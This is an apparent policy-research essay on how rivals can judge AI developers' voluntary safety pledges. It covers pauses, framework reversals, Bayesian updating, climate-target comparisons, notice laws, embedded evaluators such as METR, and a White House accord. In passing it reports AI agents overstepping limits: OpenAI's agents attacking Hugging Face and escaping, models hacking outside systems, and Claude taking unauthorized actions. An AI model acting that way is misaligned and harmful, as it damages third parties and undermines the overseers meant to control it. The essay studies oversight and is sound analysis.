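These pauses probably hurt OpenAI's business. 刘 reports that its investors were already disappointed with its growth, and that its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion in the second quarter. But the pauses are weaker evidence of restraint than a pause before anything had gone wrong would have been. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and even a developer that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation would have had good reason to stop until it could prevent a repeat. The second escape came only about a month after OpenAI announced improved controls, so a company can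 accept a pause that hurts its business and still fail to fix the problem.

Some readers quoted by 刘 doubted that outsiders could check any of this. They asked what evidence would show that OpenAI had finished securing its systems. One worried that other companies might start citing safety whenever they paused a training run that was going badly, since outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. A failing run is an unlikely explanation for OpenAI's first pause, because the Hugging Face attack gave the company an obvious reason to stop. That explanation would be harder to dismiss if a company paused without an incident.

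### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic announced a pause of that kind on November 30. Amodei said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, when a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to better secure its model weights and improve its work on preventing misalignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if not satisfied by January (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

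Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) describes an experiment the company announced. For the first 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable.

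In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's actions voluntary and unilateral. Nine months earlier, the company had given up its general promise to pause because it didn't want to hold back while rivals continued. Now it was holding back without such a promise and without waiting for rivals to do the same. But Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", and presents the delay as a way of slowing down.

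How much a six-week delay slows progress depends on the measure. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so by that measure six weeks brought about as much progress as three months had the year before.

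The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, expects less from the pretraining delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research can continue during the six-week delay, so its staff can find better ways to train the model and recover much of the lost time once pretraining begins.

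Lifland thinks the waiting period would matter more if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of its research, because every new model would then start contributing to that research two weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) reach a broadly similar result in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They also model the longer wait that Amodei wants governments to require.

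| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence: 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence: 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

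The two sets of estimates are not independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and both depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development. But the delays are short in both. Gould and Bostock's explanation is that a company can continue its research during the wait with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he imagines that the most dangerous stage of development might take six more generations of Claude, in which case waiting 14 days after each would add up to only 84 days.

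Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a delay may hurt a company's business a lot while making the world only slightly safer. If each side gains only a few days of extra safety, but a company that waits alone could lose customers to a better model for six weeks, then *L* is large compared with *a*, and a rival needs to be very sure that Anthropic will wait before matching the delay. If the commercial loss is also small, the rival could match the delay on much weaker evidence.

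Investors didn't seem to think the delay would hurt Anthropic much. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, and one day is too short to judge. But if companies can profit from announcing restraint, such announcements become less useful as signals, because companies that don't intend to hold back would want to make them too.

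It is also hard to check what Anthropic gave up. In the LessWrong comments on StanislavKrym's (2026) post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the time on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose him if it were false. That is a reasonable argument against an outright lie, but a weaker one against a pause that happened to come at a convenient time, because employees might see nothing to expose.

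Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances that outsiders can't easily see. The events of 2026 support his view. They also make the company's next moves hard to predict, because neither its written policy nor its past behavior has reliably shown how much it will give up.

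Anthropic can end each of these measures when it likes. It will judge for itself whether its security is good enough to start pretraining in January and whether its safeguards are good enough to resume releases, and it has called the 14-day wait an experiment. When a company loosens a published framework, outsiders can compare the old text with the new one. If Anthropic quietly started using a new model for research after ten days instead of 14, there might be no text to compare. Amodei says he hopes to formalize these steps over time, which would give rivals a written commitment to check, though Anthropic could still rewrite it.

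## What can a rival infer from a reversal?

When a company drops one promise, its rivals learn something about how it might treat its other promises. How much they learn depends on why the company dropped it. A developer that promised to pause but never intended to would be a bad partner in any agreement, but one that gave up a badly drafted rule might well keep a better one. The company's explanation helps only a little, since a company acting in bad faith would also give reasons that sound good. Rivals can also look at when the company changed the promise, which parts it loosened and how open it was about the change.

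### Five explanations compared

The main possible reasons for a reversal are commercial competition, demand from government customers, a changed political climate, learning that a rule was badly drafted, and never having meant the promise. More than one can apply at once, but what a rival should expect next depends on which ones do.

| Explanation | When the company reverses | What it loosens | How open it is |
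|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | When rivals are close and a rule would slow it down | Rules that cause delay | Hard to predict, since it may blame rivals or keep quiet |
| Government customers | Before or during contract talks | Only limits those customers dislike | Clear to the customer, vague to the public |
| Political climate | Soon after a change of government or policy, along with other companies | Whatever the new government opposes | Open, in terms the government likes |
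| Learning | After trying to apply the rule | Rules that were too strict, while tightening others that were too weak | Open, with evidence of what went wrong |
| Never meant | The first time the rule would cost it something | The expensive parts | As quiet as possible |

Demand from government customers explains OpenAI's military reversal well. The company was already working with DARPA, it removed the limit on military customers but kept its ban on weapons, and it told the public only that the new policy was clearer. Demand explains Google's reversal less well, because Google also dropped a promise about human rights that no customer is known to have objected to. It explains little about the changes to safety frameworks. Anthropic's narrower pause promise took effect on the day Hegseth gave the company his deadline. The timing looks suspicious, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the change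 for a year, and Anthropic rejected Hegseth's terms two days later.

The political explanation fits Google best. Google dropped its list fifteen days after President Trump's inauguration, which Sundar Pichai had attended, as Fortune pointed out. Its post also mentioned an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape", quoted in the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). But OpenAI deleted its military ban a year before Trump returned to office, and Anthropic loosened 47 commitments in October 2024, before the election. Anthropic did give the political climate as a reason for its 2026 rewrite, but Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the poor prospects for regulation were "not a very recent update", so they don't explain the timing.

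Competition better explains why companies weakened their safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic both made their safeguards depend partly on what rivals do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. But AI developers have competed hard since 2023, so a reversal in any month since then would look like a response to competition. Competition also doesn't explain why Google mostly tightened its framework in April 2026, or why OpenAI paused some of its training that summer while rivals were close behind.

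Karnofsky explains the reversal as Anthropic "learning from design flaws", and the details he gives don't all flatter the company. The old policy got many teams to cooperate on blocking jailbreaks, which he doubts they would have done otherwise. But it also led Anthropic to concentrate on a few security measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave its systems, and he worries that the company neglected more ordinary security. A company that only wanted an excuse would be less likely to give such a mixed account.

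The direction of the changes is harder to explain as learning. Trial and error should reveal some rules that are too weak as well as some that are too strict, yet companies loosened about three-quarters of the existing commitments they changed. The first drafts may have been much too ambitious, in which case most corrections would loosen them. But fixing the design flaws doesn't obviously require giving up the pause. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader objected that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, not to remove the if-then commitments entirely. Karnofsky replied that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change dramatically. If he is right, rivals should have treated the first version as provisional, and should probably treat the current one the same way.

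Anthropic's record suggests that its safety commitments were more than marketing, though Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticized OpenAI's new wording in 2024, takes a harsher view. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the company is dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. A company with only a veneer of safety should have given way the first time a promise became hard to keep, but Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on uncertain evidence and accepted a blacklisting over its limits on military use. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also temporarily stopped some training and some cybersecurity tests after the rewrite, when its policy no longer contained a general promise to pause.

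xAI is a better candidate for a promise never meant. A week after publishing a limit on dishonesty, it released a model that exceeded the limit, and it later removed the number without giving a reason. Even here, a disorganized company might have done the same things as an insincere one.

A company can also mean part of a pledge without meaning the part that matters to its rivals. Karnofsky says he and METR designed these policies mainly to press developers to build safeguards in time, to try out rules that governments might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He lists a substantial voluntary pause as "not a core goal". The pressure didn't require an ironclad promise, because a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had publicly tied to safety. On this account, Anthropic could have been sincere about the safeguards without ever firmly planning to pause. Karnofsky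 speaks only for himself, and some of his colleagues apparently described the policy as binding. But a rival that counted on a pause was relying on an outcome that one of the policies' designers had never much hoped for.

Most of these reversals can be explained without bad faith, though the evidence can't rule it out. For many purposes, a rival doesn't need to know whether a developer acted in bad faith. If competition was the main cause, rivals should expect a developer to loosen any rule that would delay it while competitors are close. If the cause was demand from the Pentagon, they should worry more about the remaining limits on military use than about the safety framework.

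### How far should a rival's trust fall?

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why the circumstances matter so much. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer is *committed*, meaning it will usually keep a promise even when doing so is expensive. Committed firms reverse a promise 10% of the time, and other firms do so 50% of the time.

Out of 100 such firms, 60 are committed, and six of those reverse. Of the other 40, 20 reverse. Committed firms make six of the 26 reversals, so a rival that sees a reversal should lower its belief that the firm is committed from 60% to about 23%.

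Now suppose that circumstances, such as a careless competitor close behind, push even committed firms to reverse 40% of the time. Then 24 of the 60 committed firms reverse, along with the same 20 others, and the rival's belief that a firm that reversed was committed falls only to 24/44, or about 55%.

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. If *p* is the initial belief, *r* the rate at which committed firms reverse and *s* the rate for other firms, the new belief is

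*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

For a given initial belief, the rival's updated belief depends only on the ratio of *r* to *s*. If the same circumstances also raised the rate for other firms from 50% to 80%, the rival's belief would fall to 43%. So a company that points to pressure has to show that the pressure would make a committed firm nearly as likely to reverse as an uncommitted one.

A rival deciding what to do also needs to know whether the firm will keep its next promise. The table extends the example to that promise, on the assumption that the same reversal rates apply.

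| | Ordinary conditions | Heavy pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Committed firms reverse | 10% | 40% |
| Other firms reverse | 50% | 50% |
| Belief that the firm is committed, before the reversal | 60% | 60% |
| Belief that the firm is committed, after the reversal | 23% | 55% |
| Chance that the firm keeps its next promise | 59% | 55% |

When the firm is under heavy pressure, the rival thinks much better of it after the reversal but has slightly less reason to rely on its next promise, because the pressure that excuses the first reversal makes another one likely. If the pressure then eased, the chance of the firm keeping its next promise would rise to about 72%. A rival that needs at least a 60% chance could then rely on the promise, but it could not in either of the cases in the table.

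To choose between these numbers, a rival would need to know how often a committed firm would reverse under the same conditions and how long those conditions will last. It can learn a little about the reversal rate from other companies. Google's stricter framework of April 2026 suggests that the pressures of that spring didn't force every developer to loosen its rules, although Google is richer than most and may have felt them less.

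A rival can also learn from a promise that a firm keeps under pressure. Suppose the rival thinks a firm is 60% likely to be committed, and that 40% of committed firms and 90% of the others would give in to a particular demand. If the firm refuses, the probability that it is committed rises to 90%. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is evidence of this kind, but mostly of how much the company cares about those particular limits.

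How much someone learns from a reversal also depends on what they believed beforehand. Williams and Freund say they were less concerned than others about Anthropic's rewrite partly because they had never expected the company to pause. In ordinary conditions, someone who had put the chance that Anthropic was committed at 20% would lower it to about 5%, a fall of 15 percentage points. Someone who started at 60% would lower it by 37 points.

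Mowshowitz reports that some people now consider safety commitments from any AI lab worthless. One company's reversal can't show that much about the others, but the reaction has some basis. If Anthropic was the developer that rivals trusted most, its reversal is evidence of heavy pressure to drop commitments as well as evidence about Anthropic, and other developers face much the same pressure.

### Why the record is hard to read

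A rival would struggle to replace the illustrative numbers with real ones, because reversals make the news much more often than kept promises do. If companies made 100 promises and reversed 20 of them, reporters might cover 16 of the reversals and only four of the 80 kept promises. Someone who follows the news would then see 16 reversals in 20 stories and might conclude that companies break 80% of their promises, when the true figure is 20%.

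Zhu avoided most of this problem by reading whole documents. But Zhu's figures cover only frameworks that companies revised, so a company that leaves its promises unchanged for years won't lower the measured rate.

Other gaps in the record make companies look more reliable than they are. Reporters can miss unannounced revisions, and some promises survive only because nothing has tested them. Anthropic's original promise to pause stood for more than two years, but by its own account the company never reached the point of having to act on it, so those years are weak evidence of what it would have done.

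Rivals also have very few companies to learn from. If six developers came under the same pressure and three of them reversed, the true reversal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%, even if the six had decided independently.

AI companies don't decide on their pledges independently. Anthropic says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and a company that can lead others to make promises may also lead them to drop promises. If it does, the followers' reversals reveal less about their character than the first company's reversal reveals about its own, because even a committed firm has more reason to give up a rule once its competitors have abandoned theirs. If one company drops a pledge and three others follow, rivals shouldn't count the four reversals as separate signs of bad faith.

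So far there is little sign that rivals are rushing to follow Anthropic. In the revisions that Google, Meta, Naver and xAI published in the months after Anthropic's, 58% of the changes to existing commitments loosened them, compared with 75% across Zhu's whole study. But the share ranged from 38% at Google to 73% at Naver, and four revisions are too few to rule out Anthropic's influence.

### What happened to corporate climate targets

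Companies have made voluntary promises about carbon emissions for longer than about AI, and many of those promises had deadlines. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu examined 1,041 firms with emissions targets that ended in 2020. They used the firms' own reports to CDP, the largest collection of corporate climate disclosures.

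| Outcome | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed the target | 88 | 8.5% |
| Target disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

A target "disappeared" if the firm had stopped mentioning it by 2021 without disclosing the outcome. For every firm that reported missing its target, between three and four others had targets that disappeared. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the airline Finnair as an example. Finnair's 2020 target was missing from that year's financial statements, but the airline had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

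A vanished target doesn't always mean that the firm failed to meet it. Jiang and colleagues could calculate the result for some of the disappeared targets from the firms' reported emissions. Of these, 63.2% would have been missed and the rest met. They think some firms quietly dropped a target they expected to miss, while others replaced theirs with a more ambitious one. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of them, although it may have helped some firms meet their targets.

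Jiang and colleagues found that missing a target had no significant effect on a firm's share price, its environmental ratings, the tone of its media coverage or the number of shareholder proposals about the environment. Yet firms had gained better ratings and more favorable coverage when they first announced the targets. If a company gains by making a promise and loses nothing by missing it, rivals can infer little about its intentions from the promise. Firms that set targets later than others tended to have worse environmental records, which may mean they had noticed that nobody was checking.

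News organizations covered only three of the 88 misses, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. Unusually, all three firms had acknowledged missing their targets in their own reports. After the articles about them, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by about 5.8% and FedEx's by about 4.2%, relative to what would normally be expected, and both firms received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases can't establish that the coverage caused these outcomes, but they support the concern raised in the study that the public may punish candid firms more than those that hide their failures.

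Something similar may have happened with AI. Anthropic explained its 2026 rewrite at length and drew heavy criticism, while xAI loosened its framework several times without explanation and drew much less attention. Anthropic had promised more, so people had more to be disappointed about. Even so, a rival that judged companies by how much criticism they received would probably trust xAI too much.

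In other ways climate targets are a poor guide to AI pledges. An emissions target has a number and a date, so anyone with the data can eventually tell whether the firm met it. Most AI pledges apply only if a model becomes dangerous, which may never happen or may be disputed. A firm can also miss an emissions target through bad luck, whereas an AI company nearly always chooses to rewrite its policy. And reporters watch a handful of AI developers far more closely than they watch a thousand firms' emissions. The 31% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI companies will drop their promises. The study is more useful as a warning that many promises can disappear with hardly anyone noticing, and that a promise's disappearance doesn't always mean failure.

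### How Chinese observers have reacted

Few Chinese reactions to these reversals are on record, and the clearest concerns Google. In February 2025 a commentary linked to the Chinese military called the end of Google's weapons ban "an extremely dangerous signal". According to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Military*, which translates the commentary, the PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, originally set up the account that published it. The commentary also urged people to use technology for the greater good, according to MLex's *China's military warns of risks following Google's AI policy shift* (2025).

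MLex reported this within a week of Google's change, so somebody connected with the Chinese military noticed quickly. That doesn't show that the military had ever relied on Google's promise. The commentary was written for the public, and Geopolitechs notes that the Chinese government had recently taken regulatory action against Google, which gave state media another reason to criticize the company.

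Chinese scholars have written more about Anthropic, but mainly about its motives for talking about safety. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) responds to a June 2026 report in which the company argued for a coordinated, verifiable slowdown. The Fudan scholars point out that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before publishing the report and released two new models five days after. They describe its limits on military use as part of its brand. Their references include a news story about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

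They also argue that Anthropic's two military limits mainly protect Americans. This is true of the limit on surveillance, but not obviously of the limit on autonomous weapons, which would matter at least as much to people abroad. The argument is stronger against a later essay by Dario Amodei. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that he called for a ban only on the "domestic use" of fully autonomous weapons. A foreign government would gain little from such a rule, even if the United States fully complied with it.

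State media have been blunter. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken its Chinese competitors for commercial gain. The article responds to a paper in which Anthropic asked Washington for tougher restrictions on Chinese AI, so the article's hostility isn't surprising. It doesn't mention Anthropic's reversals.

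These writers seem to have had little trust in Anthropic to lose when it changed its policy, because they treat its safety claims as marketing or lobbying. American critics sometimes say much the same. The Fudan scholars quote Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, describing Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing".

A few commentaries can't show what the Chinese government believes, and neither China's Foreign Ministry nor any leading Chinese AI company seems to have made a prominent public statement about these reversals. Officials and executives may have discussed them privately, or may never have thought the promises important enough to discuss.

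American companies and officials have even less evidence for judging Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, and it criticized all three for deferring to government guidance. A company without a framework can't weaken one, so the fact that it hasn't done so is no evidence that it would keep a promise. The institute thinks the ratings of these companies largely reflect China's regulatory environment. This suggests that Chinese regulation would help Americans predict the companies' behavior more than the companies' own pledges would.

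## What makes a reversal more visible or more costly?

A rival can rely more safely on a company's promise if the rival would quickly learn that the promise had been dropped, or if dropping it would hurt the company. Laws requiring notice, outside evaluators, investors, staff and a joint pledge at the White House all put some pressure on AI developers. Most of these make reversals or breaches easier to see, and a few could make them damaging to the company, but none prevents a company from weakening a promise.

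### Duties to give notice

California and the European Union both require developers to report changes to their safety frameworks. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Under the EU's rules, which Zhu also describes, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send each update to its AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

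Neither notice rule forbids a developer from weakening its pledges. A developer could drop a promise to pause, explain that its competitors had never made one, and still comply with both rules. The rules might deter a company that would be embarrassed to write down its reasons, but there is little sign of this so far. Zhu found that silent changes were no less common after California's duty took effect.

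The EU's deadline is more useful to rivals in principle because it is shorter. In the earlier example, a rival gained 2 from mutual restraint and lost 1 for each month before it noticed a reversal. Noticing after a week instead of a month would lower its reliance threshold from 0.33 to about 0.11. But the update goes to the AI Office, so a rival benefits only if the company or the regulator also publishes it.

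Requiring advance notice would help more. A rival that needs two months to restart its work has a threshold of 0.60 even if it notices a reversal within a month. If the company had to announce the change two months before it took effect, and followed the old rule until then, that rival could restart in time and would lose nothing. Neither California nor the EU requires advance notice.

### Listing every change

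Even a prompt notice may not show what changed. A company can justify a revision by saying it made its safeguards less prescriptive, without identifying the rules it loosened. The EU requires a changelog that explains how the framework changed, but Zhu thinks a line about the general theme could satisfy that too. In its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic promises a changelog as well as a justification, which is slightly more than California requires.

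Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Under this rule, Microsoft would have had to give the old and new intervals for its reviews and say that the commitment had become weaker, rather than write only that it was "adjusting" the schedule.

A redline doesn't meet all of the proposal's requirements, though Zhu suggests it would satisfy this duty automatically. In the one redline that Zhu traced in full, two of the five material changes had no stated direction. A list and a redline work better together, because readers can use the list to find the changes and the redline to check that the list is complete.

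A legal duty to publish redlines would create little work, since the company has both versions and ordinary software can compare them. It would also stop companies from choosing which revisions to mark up, as Anthropic did when it published no redline for version 3.0. Companies could still argue about which changes are material, but a redline would let outsiders see the disputed changes.

An auditor who has only the current framework will check a company against the loosened rule without knowing that it used to be stricter. Companies that signed the code already send each update to the AI Office. Zhu points out that the office could therefore measure, without any new law, how much every signatory's changelog leaves out.

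### Evaluators inside the companies

A duty to give notice applies only when a company changes the text of a policy. It doesn't show whether the company follows the policy, or whether it has dropped a practice it never wrote into one. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research is an unwritten practice, so an outsider would need to see what happens inside the company to check it.

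In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

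A month later, OpenAI described similar agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes, independently |
| Company's power over what they publish | Can require redactions of certain sensitive findings | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
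| Legal duty to continue | None | None |

Evaluators' right to publish without a company veto matters a lot, because a company with a veto could suppress any report that it had broken a promise. Boero (2026) put this right in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A delay in reporting is less serious, but it still makes a promise harder to rely on. If a rival would otherwise learn of a breach after one month, an extra month's delay raises the rival's reliance threshold from 0.33 to 0.50.

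METR's work in November shows what inside access can reveal. Anthropic's public report in August said AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. METR could also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

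Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false. But Anthropic's policy makes a doubling one of the conditions for crossing its AI research threshold, and readers of the public version couldn't have known how close the company thought it was.

The arrangement still limited what the nonprofit METR could publish. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The terms let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

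Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that the missing details could accelerate other developers. This is plausible, and anyone worried about a race should hesitate to ask companies to publish ways to speed up their research. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to accept METR's conclusions largely on trust. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the basis for the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not provide the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Anthropic's competitors and the Chinese government presumably can't see the evidence either.

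They therefore need to know how far they can trust METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence to check the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it were held to the legal standards of independence for accountants.

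Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the details. METR has since criticized the August report, which suggests that METR will publish findings the company might not welcome. But this was a fairly mild test of METR's independence, because Amodei had already named AI's growing role in building AI as his first concern, and Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. A harder test would come if METR found that Anthropic had broken a promise and the company disagreed.

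Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes. This is the most important difference from banking, where supervisors have legal authority and a bank can't make them leave. Amodei describes the commitment to embedded evaluators as voluntary and unilateral, so Anthropic could reverse it too. But it would be hard to reverse quietly, because METR would know immediately and would have strong reason to tell people. A rival could treat the end of the arrangement as a warning even if it never learned what the evaluators had seen.

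An evaluator needs more than access to be useful. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. Both companies' arrangements are only weeks old, so it is too early to know whether having evaluators on site makes a company less likely to drop a promise.

### Investors and consumers

Anthropic's stock market listing gave it another reason to be accurate. Under US securities law, investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in the document that registers its shares, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended version of this document that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress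 and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

This admission was significant because the same threshold determines which models fall under Anthropic's remaining promises to delay. METR's findings or the risk of a lawsuit may have encouraged the company to make it. But three more months of rapid progress since Anthropic's August report could explain the change without outside pressure.

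Securities law punishes false statements, so a company that truthfully tells investors it has a policy on pausing can generally rewrite that policy a year later without penalty. Filings also tend to contain more warnings than promises. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report that Basu (2026) cites in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A warning like this helps protect the company from lawsuits if something goes wrong, without committing it to anything.

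The threat of lawsuits could lead companies to promise less or to make their promises vaguer. The threat also affects companies unequally. OpenAI, for example, has not listed its shares, and Sam Altman said in September that it would delay listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

Consumer protection law offers a closer precedent for punishing a reversal. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair and deceptive practices, brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. Gateway had promised not to share its customers' personal information but rented it to marketers. It then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new policy to information it had already collected. The company settled. So even when a company is free to revise its policy, it can't always apply the revision to people who relied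 on the old version.

A similar case over a promise to pause would be harder to bring. Gateway's customers had handed over their data while the old promise was in force, so the Commission could identify who had relied on it and how. An AI developer's customers would struggle to show that a promise about future models had affected what they bought. The developer's competitors may have relied on the promise much more, but consumer law isn't designed to protect them.

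### Directors and employees

A company's board can delay a reversal or refuse to approve it. Anthropic's board already had to approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but that requirement didn't prevent version 3.0. The directors may have accepted the same arguments as the managers who proposed it. They may also have insisted on improvements first, but outsiders can't tell.

Employees can penalize a reversal more heavily because AI companies compete so hard to hire them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do.

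If Amodei is right, a company that drops a practice may lose the people who came for it. But he is describing what a company gains by adopting a good practice, and it may lose less by abandoning one, because people who already work there may have friends on the team, a project to finish and shares in the company. Staff pressure has also become less effective at Google, where employees helped end one Pentagon contract in 2018 but failed to stop another in 2026.

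A resignation can still attract attention. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about AI's threat to humanity. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and other industry leaders then said that AI development needed to slow down. The resignation may have helped prompt these statements, but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, so the leaders had other reasons to speak up.

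Warnings that stay inside a company are easier to ignore. Basu summarizes a New York Times investigation that found OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

California's law prohibits developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report to the authorities a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection could help expose a company that was secretly breaching its framework. It is less useful against a reversal, because an employee who learns of a plan to loosen the framework usually has no violation to report.

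### The White House accord

Six companies promised to adopt several of these checks when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. As Hiscott and Hendrycks explain, "super intelligence" here is just President Trump's preferred name for AI. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control and audit that it says developers should establish:

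1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it doesn't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

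The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The four layers could help catch a company that breaks its own rules, but they do much less about a company that rewrites them. An auditor who assesses whether the controls work doesn't have to check whether they are as strict as last year's. If a developer doubles the level of risk it will accept, its controls may pass the audit more easily. The auditor also reports to the company's own board, so rivals may never learn what it found.

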